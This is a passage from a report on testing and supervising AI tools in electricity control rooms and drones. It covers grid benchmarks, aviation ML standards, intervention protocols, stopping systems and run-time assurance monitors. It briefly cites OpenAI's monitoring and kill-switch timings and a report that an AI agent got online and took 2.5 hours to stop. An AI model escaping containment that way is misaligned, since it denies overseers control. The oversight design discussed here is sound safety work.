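CIP-010 requires utilities to record the software versions, network ports and security patches on important computer systems, authorise changes to those systems, and check that a change hasn't weakened security controls. It doesn't require them to check whether a new model is more accurate than the old one. If retraining replaces only a data file, the recorded software version may not change. The security rules also centre on equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, so they may not cover a computer that only forecasts tomorrow's demand.

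| Failure | Half-hourly assessment | Report of lost capability | Change control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice leaves a line at risk of overload | Usually catches it, up to 30 minutes later | No | No |
| AI overestimates a limit that the assessment also uses | No | No | No |
| Alarm summary omits an overheating transformer | Only if the fault affects data in the assessment | No | No |
| Tomorrow's demand forecast is 600 MW too low | Not until the shortage is near | No | No |
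| Retraining makes a model less accurate | Only through effects on the grid | No | May record the change, but doesn't test accuracy |
| Control centre loses all monitoring for an hour | Staff can't rely on it | Yes | No |

Even if staff notice a bad recommendation, they may not be able to find its cause. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities couldn't reconstruct "what an AI system read, what it did and why".

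### What a shared grid test would contain

A shared test would need several common network models so that every vendor faces the same problems. Researchers have used one standard 118-node network for decades, but its data and many worked solutions are public and may be in a language model's training data. Synthetic grids are a better starting point. Texas A&M University, for example, has published a fictional 2,000-node grid that covers much of Texas and behaves realistically without copying the real network. Testers could publish one version for practice and keep altered versions secret for scoring.

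The cases should include rare combinations of events, such as the loss of two lines during a heatwave or a rapid rise in voltage while several generators are out of service. As with the staged approaches to a wire, the test needs at least 299 different cases, with no failures, to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. That rate won't apply directly to daily use, because dangerous cases will be far more common in the test.

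Some test cases should contain corrupted data. For example, a meter might freeze at 300 MW while the actual flow on the line rises to 480 MW. A good tool would detect that the readings from the two ends of the line no longer agree, and would warn staff not to trust the frozen one. Each corrupted case should have a version with correct data, because otherwise a tool could get a perfect score by flagging every reading as unreliable. Testers should also try false data that an attacker has made consistent, with both ends of the line showing 300 MW.

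Testers should have control-room staff handle the same kinds of cases with and without the tool, because staff using an AI can make more errors than either would alone. Suppose staff make errors in 5 of 100 cases on their own, and the AI gives wrong advice in 6. If staff using the AI accept 4 of the 6 wrong recommendations and reject 3 of the 94 correct ones in favour of something worse, they make 7 errors. Many utilities already train staff on simulators and could use them for this test. Staff shouldn't see the same case twice, because they would remember the answer, so testers need two sets of cases of equal difficulty. One group should use the tool on the first set and the other group on the second.

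Testers should score a tool mainly on the physical consequences of its decisions. Suppose tool A makes 10 errors in 100 cases, and each cuts off 2 MW of demand for half an hour. Tool B makes one error, which cuts off 900 MW for three hours. Tool B is right 99% of the time, but it leaves 2,700 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, compared with 10 for tool A. Measuring unserved demand also penalises a tool that disconnects customers unnecessarily. Most cases will end without a power cut, so testers should also record how far and for how long lines or voltages exceeded their limits. They should report the worst case as well as the total, because a utility may be able to tolerate many small errors but not one regional blackout.

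Testers should report the exact version and settings behind every result, and test again after each update. The vendor will learn something from each round, even if it sees only the scores, so testers could replace a third of the secret cases each time and keep the rest to compare the new version with the old one on identical cases. Language models should attempt each case several times.

### Different grids and confidential network models

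An AI tool that scores well on a fictional Texas grid may not work in Vermont, because grids differ in their equipment, weather, mix of generation and operating procedures. Stewart and colleagues note that developers need to tune AI models to the place where utilities will use them. But utilities have to keep their network models confidential, so vendors can't simply test on them.

One answer is to split the test into two parts. A laboratory runs the common part on synthetic grids and publishes the results. The utility then runs the local part on its own network and computers, using a standard script that creates disturbances and calculates scores. The utility shares only the scores, and the vendor can supply its model as a sealed package.

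Local scores are hard to compare because some grids are easier to run than others. If a tool prevents overloads in 97% of cases on one network and 91% on another, the second network may be under more strain. Each utility should therefore run the same cases with no action and with its existing method. If the existing method achieves 96% on the first network and 80% on the second, the tool has helped the second utility far more.

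Separate results for each grid are also more informative than one average. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* compared models on each demand series and counted the series on which one model's errors were significantly smaller than another's. The results of a shared test could likewise show, for example, that a tool beat the existing method on 31 of 40 grids, with a description of the nine where it didn't. A utility could then check how the tool did on grids similar to its own.

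Small utilities would probably benefit most. According to Stewart and colleagues, large utilities can test tools on their own testbeds or with research institutions, while small ones have less room to experiment. Many small utilities will adopt AI anyway. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for example, offers its generative AI system, VoltWrite, to other rural electric cooperatives. One thorough common test of such a product could serve every cooperative that buys it, and each would then need only the shorter local part. A utility without the engineers to run the local part could give its network model to a national laboratory under a confidentiality agreement and have the laboratory run the test.

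## Testing AI used in unmanned aircraft

Aviation has detailed and widely accepted rules for testing software, which the electricity industry lacks. But engineers designed those rules for code that people write line by line, and most drones don't go through the full certification process that enforces them. A drone company testing a trained model has to piece together a method from draft standards, regulators' guidance and its own experience. The figures in the examples below are invented unless a source is given.

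### Why ordinary software assurance doesn't fit a trained model

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace code to requirements. For example, if the propellers must stop within one second of landing, engineers record which lines of code carry out that requirement. Reviewers can then find requirements that have no code, and code that serves no requirement and might do something unexpected. Engineers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because an untested line may hide a fault.

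In 2021 the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE published a joint statement of concerns about applying this method to machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) discusses the main problems. A neural network that detects aircraft in camera images may contain millions of weights, which are numbers set during training. Nobody can identify which weights recognise a helicopter, so reviewers can't check whether any are missing or unnecessary.

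Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have run, does not show how well a neural network has been tested. An ordinary program runs different lines for different inputs, but a network uses all of its neurons to some degree on every image. A test with one photograph of an empty sky can therefore reach 100% coverage without showing whether the network can detect a plane.

The model may also behave differently on the aircraft than it did in the laboratory. Developers train it on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small processor, often with less precise numbers. If the original gives a distant plane a score of 0.503 and the converted version gives it 0.497, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will report the plane in the laboratory but miss it in flight.

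### What ED-324 would require

SAE and EUROCAE are writing a standard to fill this gap (SAE ARP6983, EUROCAE ED-324). It treats the model and the software that prepares its data as one unit and adds steps for that unit to the usual development process. The table shows these steps applied to a camera system that detects other aircraft.

| Step | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Works out how serious a failure would be | A missed plane could lead to a collision |
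| Requirements | States what the unit must do, and in which conditions | Detect a small plane from 1.6 km away, in daylight and clear air |
| Data management | Sets quality criteria, then collects the data and divides them into training, validation and test sets | Include enough helicopters at dusk, and keep all images from one flight in the same set |
| Model design | Builds, trains and tunes the model | Choose a network small enough for the drone's processor |
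| Verification | Checks the data and the trained model against the requirements | Measure detection on flights that the model has never seen |
| Implementation | Shows that the model performs as well on the aircraft as it did in development | Repeat the tests with the drone's own camera and processor |

The conditions in the requirements form the operating envelope, which aviation engineers call the operational design domain. These conditions determine what data the developer needs. If the envelope includes dusk but only 400 of 200,000 training images show dusk, the developer has to collect more dusk images or narrow the envelope. Images from one flight belong in the same set, either training or test, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a model trained on one will do well on the next.

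The first edition will cover only models whose weights are fixed before flight. An operator could still collect flight data, retrain the model on the ground and test the new version. This limit is sensible because 50 drones that each learned from their own flights would soon be running 50 different, untested models.

The first edition also leaves out the most dangerous functions. Aviation engineers grade functions from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits its use to level C and below. Software that could bring a heavy drone down on a crowd would probably rank higher. The standard also excludes security and human factors, so meeting it wouldn't show whether a remote pilot understands the system's warnings.

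The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but missed that date. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Worked examples and a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, should follow in June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic objection from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which finds the draft too focused on how developers build a model and not enough on testing the finished product. The FAA would prefer measurements such as the model's expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. This would suit operators, who can measure a product's errors without seeing the vendor's training records. But measurements alone can't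 establish very low failure rates, because the tests would take centuries, so evidence about the development process is still useful.

### What regulators ask for during operation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance before any common standard existed. EASA sorts AI into three levels: level 1 assists people, level 2 works with them as a team, and level 3 is more autonomous. The guidance that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe covers levels 1 and 2. Collision avoidance that acts before a remote pilot can respond probably belongs to level 3, so the drone functions that most need guidance may have to wait for it.

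EASA wants developers to put a number on how well a model will perform on new data. One simple way is to test it on *n* independent examples. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is then no higher than

test error + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

If a detector is wrong on 2% of 10,000 independent images, the bound is 2% plus 1.2 points, or 3.2%. But if the 10,000 images come from only 100 flights, *n* is 100 and the bound rises to about 14%. Both bounds apply only to flights in the same mix of conditions as the test.

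Once the system is flying, EASA expects it to record data to monitor whether people are using it safely, to let the company that obtained the approval keep assessing its safety, and to help investigators after an accident. For a collision avoidance system, this would mean saving camera images as well as the manoeuvres. People who use the system must also get explanations they can act on. For example, "Aircraft ahead, descending" would help a remote pilot more than a confidence score.

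If the company changes the processor or another part of the platform the model runs on, the old approval doesn't automatically carry over, and the company has to work out which earlier evidence still holds.

The FAA has so far worked case by case. For example, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network meets the existing rules. This was a deliberately easy start, because the network only suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. (Cofer works for Collins.) The FAA-funded *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* reviewed methods for more demanding functions, including current ways to verify AI, run-time assurance and contingency management (planning what the aircraft does when something goes wrong). It concluded that aviation needs new AI standards and certification processes, and more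 research on real-time monitoring. The project ended in September 2024 but the report only came out in June 2026, so its review may miss recent methods.

### Drones outside full certification

Most commercial drones in the United States weigh less than 55 pounds and fly under the FAA's Part 107 rules, which don't require the aircraft to be certified. In the European Union, small drones in the low-risk "open" category don't need certification either, and many in the "specific" category fly based on a risk assessment of the operation. ED-324 and EASA's certification guidance therefore don't automatically apply to these drones. An operator can still require parts of ED-324 in a purchase contract, such as separate test flights and repeating the tests on the drone's own processor.

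A US operator currently needs a waiver or exemption to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), and must show the FAA how the drones will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). The proposed Part 108 would replace these individual permissions with general rules for drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds loaded and fly no higher than 400 feet (Holland & Knight, 2025).

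Under Part 108, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets accepted standards and say which methods it used to check, instead of going through full certification. FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) lists what else the manufacturer would have to promise, including a programme to keep the aircraft safe after approval, safety bulletins when problems appear, and access for FAA staff to witness tests. This could work well for batteries or propellers, but it is harder to see what a manufacturer would declare about a trained model while ED-324 is still a draft.

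### What data Parts 108 and 146 would collect

Operators would have to report each drone's flight hours, make, model and serial number, as well as interrupted flights, technical faults, security incidents and emergencies. The FAA already collects some of this from operators with waivers and exemptions. Under the FAA's *UAS Monthly Flight Reports User Guide*, these operators file monthly summaries of flights, immediate landings and encounters with other aircraft.

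The FAA could use flight hours and emergencies to calculate failure rates for each type of drone, but its list of required data doesn't include the software version. Suppose a fleet has two emergencies in 20,000 hours on version 7.1 and four in 5,000 hours on version 7.2. The combined rate is one in about 4,200 hours, but the rate on version 7.2 is eight times the rate on version 7.1. If both versions were equally safe, the chance of at least four of the six emergencies occurring on version 7.2 would be less than 2%. The FAA should ask for the version, and operators can record it whether or not the rule requires it.

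The reports would also omit failures that nobody notices. If a drone fails to detect a plane that passes 300 metres away, there may be no emergency to report.

The proposed Part 146 covers companies that supply data to drone operators, for instance to keep drones apart. They would have to state the minimum performance of each service, prove that they can meet it, and show that their procedures for software updates follow FAA requirements. An operator that buys such a service could ask for the same evidence and rerun its own tests after each update.

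These requirements are not yet law and may change before the final rule is published. The rule went on 10 July 2026 to the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and it was still there on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed its 7 December deadline, and the review was still going on the next day (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

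The most disputed part of the proposal is which aircraft a drone must be able to detect. Many planes and helicopters broadcast their position by radio, using a system called ADS-B, but some older aircraft don't. Under the proposal, drones would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in the busy airspace around larger airports and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would generally have to give way to drones, except when taking off or landing. More than half of about 3,100 public comments discussed who should give way, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), which reopened the question for comment for two weeks in January.

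Drone companies disagree about whether every Part 108 drone should have to detect and avoid other aircraft. Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch* reports that Amazon supports this requirement, partly because the same sensors help with birds and kites. Wing, a rival delivery company, argues that requiring drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position would add weight and complexity that the benefits would not always justify.

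CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* makes what seems the strongest criticism of the proposal: population density indicates how many people a falling drone could hit, but not how likely the drone is to meet a plane. A crop-spraying plane may fly at 50 feet over fields where almost nobody lives. A company that flies drones over such fields should test them against aircraft that don't broadcast their position, even if the final rule doesn't require it.

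### Where the standards are missing

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has tracked gaps in drone standards since 2020. The table lists the gaps from its *Gaps Progress Report* (2025) that matter most for testing AI.

| Subject | Gap | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and AI | Neither regulations nor standards support fully autonomous flight | A classification of AI techniques is out, and work on a standard for evaluating autonomous drones, UL 4601, was due to start in January 2026 |
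| Detect and avoid | Small drones can't carry the equipment that older standards assume | ASTM F3442-25 sets performance requirements, but the test method is still in development |
| Software | Standards for crewed aircraft don't suit a system that includes ground stations and cloud services | ASTM F3201-24 is out, and a revision for BVLOS flights is in progress |
| Flight recorders | Drones need their own standard for crash-protected recorders | A standard for lightweight recorders has been in development since 2021 |
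| Safety after approval | Rules from crewed aviation leave gaps for drones | Several committees are working on it, but ANSI lists no new standards since 2020 |

All five have a "green" status from the 2020 roadmap, which means work is moving forward, but a standard with that status can have made very little progress. ANSI listed UL 4601 as in development in June 2020, and more than five years later the committee to write it was still forming. The November 2025 edition is the last in this series, so buyers will have to check the status of each standard themselves.

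The gap in testing detect-and-avoid systems is narrower but more urgent. Manufacturers have a standard for how well these systems should perform, ASTM F3442, but no agreed way to test whether a system meets it. The FAA has also approved some operators whose systems differ substantially from F3442, and ASTM is writing a separate standard for those systems. Two drones could then meet different standards, which would make them hard to compare.

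### Existing test sites and programmes

NIST has developed inexpensive flight tests that use buckets on wooden stands. A remote pilot flies from bucket to bucket and lines up the drone's camera with a target inside each one. The score measures how precisely the pilot and drone work together, and small symbols in the buckets show how much detail the camera picks up. Anyone can build the course, so results from different places are comparable. But the buckets stay still, and the tests don't measure how the drone would react to an approaching helicopter.

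LINA is a shared facility in the Zurich area for developing and testing autonomous systems, including drones. Teams can try out unfinished software there without endangering the public. Their results will be comparable only if they fly the same scenarios and score them the same way.

The FAA's BEYOND programme collects data from real BVLOS operations and evidence of their benefits to society. Its first phase ended in 2025. Daleo's *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (2026) reports that a second phase, announced in August 2026, will look at flights around airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. Real flights include conditions that a test site can't reproduce, but the data are useful only if they are accurate. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that government auditors told the FAA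 to validate the programme's data and explain how it uses them to make policy, and the FAA agreed.

### A shared test for detecting and avoiding aircraft

A shared test should start with how far away a drone must detect another aircraft to have time to avoid it. Suppose a drone flies at 73 mph, the top speed of Amazon's MK30, towards a small plane approaching at 120 mph, so that the gap closes at about 86 metres per second. If the drone needs three seconds to detect the plane and react, and then descends 250 feet at 5 metres per second, it needs about 18 seconds. It therefore has to detect the plane from about 1.6 kilometres away, the distance used in the earlier table. Testers should count any later detection as a miss.

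The test encounters should include helicopters, gliders and crop-spraying planes as well as ordinary planes, and the aircraft should approach from all sides, not just head-on. Some should climb, descend or turn, and only some should broadcast their position. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has used radar records to build statistical models of how aircraft move, which could supply realistic flight paths. Many of the aircraft should pass at a safe distance, because otherwise a drone that dives whenever it detects an aircraft would get a perfect score. As with the grid tests, some cases should stay secret.

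**Weather and light.** Suppose the operating envelope includes four kinds of light, three ranges of visibility, dry and wet weather, and three backgrounds: sky, trees and buildings. That makes 72 combinations. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1% in every combination, testers need at least 299 encounters without a miss in each, or 21,528 in all. Testers can run that many only in simulation. They should also fly some encounters with a real plane at a safe height above the drone, and compare the results with simulations of the same flights.

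Testers should repeat the same encounters with sensor faults, such as a dirty lens, a frozen camera image or delayed position messages. With a five-second delay, a plane flying at 120 mph is about 270 metres from where the drone expects it. A frozen image of empty sky is especially misleading because the system raises no false alarms and appears to work perfectly. The score should depend both on whether the drone avoids the plane and on whether it recognises the fault and takes a safe action, such as landing.

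**Misses and false alarms.** Vendors can reduce misses by making a detector more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms. If a detector examines ten images a second and wrongly reports a plane in one of every 100,000 images, it raises 36 false alarms per 100 flight hours. The table compares this setting with two stricter ones for a fleet that flies 200 hours a day.

| Setting | Planes missed or detected too late | False alarms per 100 hours | Unnecessary manoeuvres per day |
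|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2% | 36 | 72 |
| Medium | 5% | 4 | 8 |
| Strict | 12% | 0.5 | 1 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a 2% miss rate and 0.5 false alarms per 100 hours, even though no single setting achieves both. Testers should report both figures at the setting customers will use.

A drone's avoidance system can also cause collisions, for example if the drone descends to avoid a plane and meets a helicopter below. Testers can measure the system's overall effect by running each encounter with and without it and counting near collisions, which aviation researchers usually define as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose 10,000 encounters produce 500 near collisions without the system. With it, 40 of those remain and 15 new ones occur. The total falls from 500 to 55, a ratio of 0.11, so the system reduces near collisions by 89%. Testers should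 also report the 15 new ones separately, because the system caused them.

After release, operators should send back the software version, the hours flown in each kind of weather, every avoidance manoeuvre and the sensor recordings around it. Finding aircraft that the drone failed to detect takes more effort, but some aircraft broadcast their position. The operator can collect these broadcasts with a receiver on the ground and check whether the drone's cameras detected the same aircraft without using the radio signal.

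Suppose 400 broadcasting aircraft came within range of the cameras in three months, and the cameras detected 352 of them in time, or 88%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the system detected 96% in tests before release, chance probably doesn't explain the drop, and engineers should look for a cause such as dirty lenses or more flights at dusk. This check may overstate how well the system detects aircraft that don't broadcast, since they may be smaller and harder to see (paragliders, for example). Operators should repeat some staged encounters with non-broadcasting aircraft each year.

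### Why results may not transfer to another drone

The same detection software can pass on one drone and fail on another. If the drone in the example could descend at only 2.5 metres per second, it would need about 33 seconds to react and get clear, and would have to detect the plane from 2.9 kilometres instead of 1.6. With a camera 4,000 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a plane with a 10-metre wingspan is about 24 pixels across at 1.6 kilometres but 13 at 2.9. The software might be very good at recognising a plane 24 pixels across but poor at recognising one that is 13 pixels across.

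A camera with a wider view can cause the same problem on the same drone, as in the earlier wire example. Moving the camera can also matter, because a propeller may block part of its view or shake the image. A slower processor uses up more of the three seconds available for detection and reaction. Radar avoids some of the problems cameras have in poor light, but spinning propellers can disturb its signal, so we can infer little about one type of sensor from a good result with the other.

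The encounters, the simulator's flight paths and the scoring rules can stay the same for every drone. The manufacturer has to measure each airframe's speed, rate of descent and reaction time, and repeat the detection tests with the sensors in their final positions. A short check is probably enough for models that differ only in body colour. If the camera, processor or flight performance differs, the manufacturer should report separate results, and an operator should check that the airframe and sensors in the test report match the drone it is buying.

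## Deciding in advance what a bad result triggers

Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues they lacked guidance on how to respond when monitoring finds a problem. One asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" Without a plan, the people on duty have to improvise while the problem gets worse. They may not have the authority to switch the system off, and the manager who bought it may want another week of data.

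*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US Department of Defense settle such questions before a system enters service. Developers would write protocols for monitoring, incidents and retesting, and a bad finding could send a system already in use back for reassessment. The framework doesn't specify who decides or what performance is acceptable, so each organisation has to settle both itself.

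### The parts of a protocol

The table shows an intervention protocol for the two systems from the inventory. Figures in this section are illustrative unless they come with a source.

| Part | Demand forecast | Drone obstacle detection |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The chart of daily errors raises an alarm | A remote pilot or a footage review finds a wire that the system missed |
| Action | Replace the forecast and buy extra reserves | Stop flights beyond the remote pilot's sight |
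| Decision-maker | Scheduler on duty | Remote pilot on duty |
| Time limit | Before the next forecast goes out at 10 a.m. | Before the next take-off |
| Fallback | The previous forecasting method, which still runs every day | Slow flights within the remote pilot's sight |
| Record | Errors, model version, who decided and when, and which schedules used the bad forecasts | Footage, software version, who decided and when, and earlier flights on the same route |
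| Conditions for resuming | Known cause, a pass on recorded cases, and 14 days of shadow running | Known cause, and 299 staged approaches without a miss |

Missing evidence should also be a trigger. If no meter readings have arrived for three days, nobody knows how accurate the forecast is, and the error chart will show no new errors. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a similar rule for a central system that can stop AI models on the company's research computers. If that system goes down, the models' output stops.

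The time limit depends on how soon harm could follow, and it has to cover detection, decision and action together. OpenAI's figures suggest that the stop itself can be the quickest part. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying model activity. The most serious alerts go to three teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and the order to stop. OpenAI reports that its central stopping system then halts a job's output within 35 seconds.

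A fast stop is still worth having. Earlier in the year, OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop one agent (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). But the 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's own research workloads. A utility that uses an OpenAI model in its control room needs its own way to disconnect the model and should time how long that takes.

OpenAI's rule also makes stopping the default, since staff must show that an alarm is false before continuing. That works well when a pause does little harm, which isn't always true in a control room.

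Whoever is on duty should be able to restrict a system without anyone else's approval. Returning it to full use is less urgent, so that can require approval from two people, one of whom should have no stake in the system's success.

Suppose a model that examines power-line photographs has been missing defects since an update. Restoring the old version protects future inspections, but engineers also have to recheck every photograph the new version cleared. They can do this only if the log shows which version examined each photograph. Some effects, such as a power cut, cannot be undone, so bad results in systems that can cause them should trigger intervention earlier.

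### How strong the response should be

Responses range from closer monitoring to permanent withdrawal, and an operator doesn't have to try them in order. If a drone's software can stop the propellers in mid-air, as at Pendleton, the operator should ground the whole fleet after the first event.

Closer monitoring leaves the system in use, so it suits cases where the evidence is weak and any harm would be slow, such as two bad forecasts in a week. The operator might review errors every day instead of every month, and should set an end date, because otherwise monitoring can become a way to do nothing. Monitoring also takes resources. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

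Human approval suits a system whose mistakes staff can recognise in the time they have. A dispatcher who must approve 90 switching actions an hour has 40 seconds for each, even with no other work. Approval also catches few errors in a demand forecast, because a wrong number looks much like a right one.

Narrowing the operating envelope makes sense when failures cluster in one condition. Suppose a drone company makes a fifth of its flights at dusk, but eight of the ten times its drones failed to detect a wire were at dusk. Chance alone would produce a cluster at least this strong less than once in 10,000 times, so the company can ban dusk flights and keep the rest. If there had been only three failures, two of them at dusk, chance would be a reasonable explanation, because it would put at least two of three at dusk about 10% of the time. A ban might then leave the real cause in place.

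Returning to an earlier version is often the quickest repair when trouble starts right after an update. It won't help if conditions have changed, since last year's demand model accounts even less well for this year's heat pumps. The old version may also contain a security flaw that the update fixed, or require data in a format that the utility no longer uses. Engineers can find a format mismatch beforehand by starting up the archived version every few months.

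A fallback is the better choice when nobody knows the cause, because it doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. It usually performs worse than the AI did at its best, and it works only if someone has maintained it.

Withdrawal is for systems that can't meet their requirements at a reasonable cost, or whose failures are severe and remain unexplained. Jones and colleagues ask utilities to decide who has the authority to take an AI system out of service permanently. It's better to settle this before investing years and millions of dollars in the system.

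### When switching off is dangerous

Suppose an AI system sends new instructions to 400 batteries every 15 minutes, or 1,600 instructions an hour. Two dispatchers who each enter one instruction a minute can send only 120 an hour. If they switch the AI off and do its job by hand, most of the batteries will keep following old instructions while demand changes. Jones and colleagues suggest that such a system might switch to conservative fixed rules instead of shutting down. For example, the batteries could charge at night and discharge between 5 and 8 p.m. This would waste some of their value, but dispatchers could supervise it.

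A sudden stop can also endanger a drone fleet. If a company orders 20 drones back to one base at once, and the base can land one a minute, the last drone will wait 20 minutes. If each has 12 minutes of spare battery, eight will run out of power before they can land. The company should first stop new take-offs, then send some drones to other landing sites.

Staff may also have lost the skill that the fallback requires, so a utility should compare the fallback with the AI in its current, faulty state before switching. A forecast by a scheduler who hasn't made one by hand for two years may be off by 6%. An AI forecast whose error has doubled from 2% to 4% would still be more accurate, and the utility should keep using it with extra reserves until it has something better. To stay in practice, schedulers could make their own forecast one day a week before they look at the AI's.

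Jones and colleagues also ask whether staff can take over without restarting or reconfiguring the system. A manual override that takes ten minutes to start is of little use in a fast emergency. They suggest keeping traditional control systems running as active backups, which costs more but removes the delay.

### Run-time assurance

Some failures happen too fast for a person to intervene. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in the five seconds a remote pilot might need to notice a problem and react. Run-time assurance gives the decision to intervene to a small, separate piece of software.

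The idea owes much to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software while it was running. A new, complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simpler one that engineers already trust stands by. A decision module selects which one has control.

Choosing when to switch is difficult. A drone that is 10 metres inside its permitted area and flying outwards at 20 metres per second hasn't crossed any limit, but no controller can stop it in time. The module therefore has to switch while the simple controller can still recover.

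ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out an architecture of this kind for aviation. The 2017 edition covered only unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021) explain the reasons for the revision in *ASTM F3269*. Their group included engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, so interest in the method extends beyond drone companies.

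Applied to a drone with a trained route planner, the method repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The planner proposes a command, such as "continue north at 20 metres per second".
2. The monitor reads the drone's position and speed, and checks that the readings are recent and plausible.
3. The monitor calculates whether the recovery function, a simple program that brakes and hovers, could still keep the drone inside its limits.
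4. If there is enough room, the switch passes the planner's command to the motors. If not, it ignores the planner and puts the recovery function in control.
5. The recovery function stays in control until the drone meets the conditions for handing back.

The planner may be a neural network that nobody can verify line by line. F3269 is meant for such functions, and for off-the-shelf products that never went through the usual aerospace process. According to ASTM, the strict requirements apply to the run-time assurance components, which must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an architecture meant to preserve safety even though the learned component may still behave unexpectedly.

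Run-time assurance works only if the monitor can be simple. A few lines of ordinary code can check position, speed or altitude against a limit, but checking whether a camera image contains a wire takes another trained model, which brings back the original problem. Run-time assurance is therefore much more convincing for keeping a drone out of forbidden airspace than for keeping it away from wires.

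The recovery action must also be safe wherever it happens. A drone that brakes to a hover is safe over a field but less safe in the path of a helicopter. Where limits can conflict, engineers have to rank them in advance, and most would probably let a drone cross a boundary to avoid a collision.

### A drone approaching a boundary

Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. The system needs 0.7 seconds to detect the problem and switch, and the drone then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The stopping-distance formula from the wire example gives:

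20 × 0.7 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 14 + 50 = 64 metres

The monitor must therefore switch at least 64 metres before the boundary, which leaves no margin. If a tailwind reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, the distance grows to about 81 metres, and a position error of 3 metres raises it to 84. Engineers should use the worst braking they have measured within the operating envelope, rather than the average.

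The monitor should recalculate the distance as the speed changes. At 10 metres per second the drone needs only 19.5 metres, so a fixed limit of 64 metres would interrupt many slow flights needlessly. The formula also assumes that the drone can stop in the air, but a fixed-wing drone has to turn away. With a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, its turning radius is 20²/4 = 100 metres, so the monitor must trigger the turn at least 114 metres before the boundary when the drone approaches it head-on.

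Once the drone has stopped, the monitor shouldn't hand control straight back to the planner. The planner might head for the boundary again, and the two could alternate until the battery ran down. The monitor could wait until the drone is at least 100 metres inside the boundary and the planner has proposed only safe commands for ten seconds. After a second switch on the same flight, the drone should go home or land.

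All of this fails if the monitor relies on the same faulty sensor as the planner. Suppose a satellite receiver places the drone 40 metres further from the boundary than it is. The monitor switches when the reading is 64 metres, but only 24 metres remain. The drone travels 14 metres before it starts to brake, crosses the boundary at about 18 metres per second, and stops 40 metres beyond it. If the position reading freezes at 150 metres, the monitor never switches. A monitor at Pendleton that took its altitude from the same lidar as the flight software would also have registered the drones as landed.

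A second sensor of a different type, such as a camera that tracks the ground, helps. When the two readings differ by more than 10 metres, the monitor can't determine which is right, but it can use the shorter distance and stop the drone. With a third sensor, the monitor could reject a faulty reading that doesn't match the other two, but the extra sensor would add weight and use more power.

Shared faults also mean that the AI itself must be more reliable. The earlier limit of one dangerous AI failure in 100,000 hours was based on a monitor that catches 99% of these failures. If 5% of them come from a sensor that the AI and the monitor share, the monitor can catch at most 95%. The AI must then be at least five times as reliable, with less than one dangerous failure in 500,000 hours.

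### A forecast that gets worse in January

A grid operator usually has hours to respond to a bad forecast, so people have time to decide what to do. But much of the harm comes from other decisions that rely on the forecast. According to Jones and colleagues, forecast errors lead utilities to hold the wrong reserves, and large errors can force them to make more expensive corrections in real time.

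At 9 a.m. on a Monday in January, a utility's cumulative-sum chart crosses its limit because forecasts for cold mornings have been about 150 MW too low. The scheduler on duty spends 20 minutes checking that the meter data are complete and then follows the protocol. The utility uses the previous method for the 10 a.m. forecast and buys 150 MW of extra reserves for the six coldest hours of the next day.

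The chart shows the decline starting around 3 January, so engineers look for anything that changed at about that time. The utility's own log shows no update. By Wednesday they find that the weather supplier changed its model on 3 January and now forecasts dawn temperatures 1.5 degrees too high. If demand is as sensitive to temperature as Santee Cooper's, this error accounts for the 150 MW.

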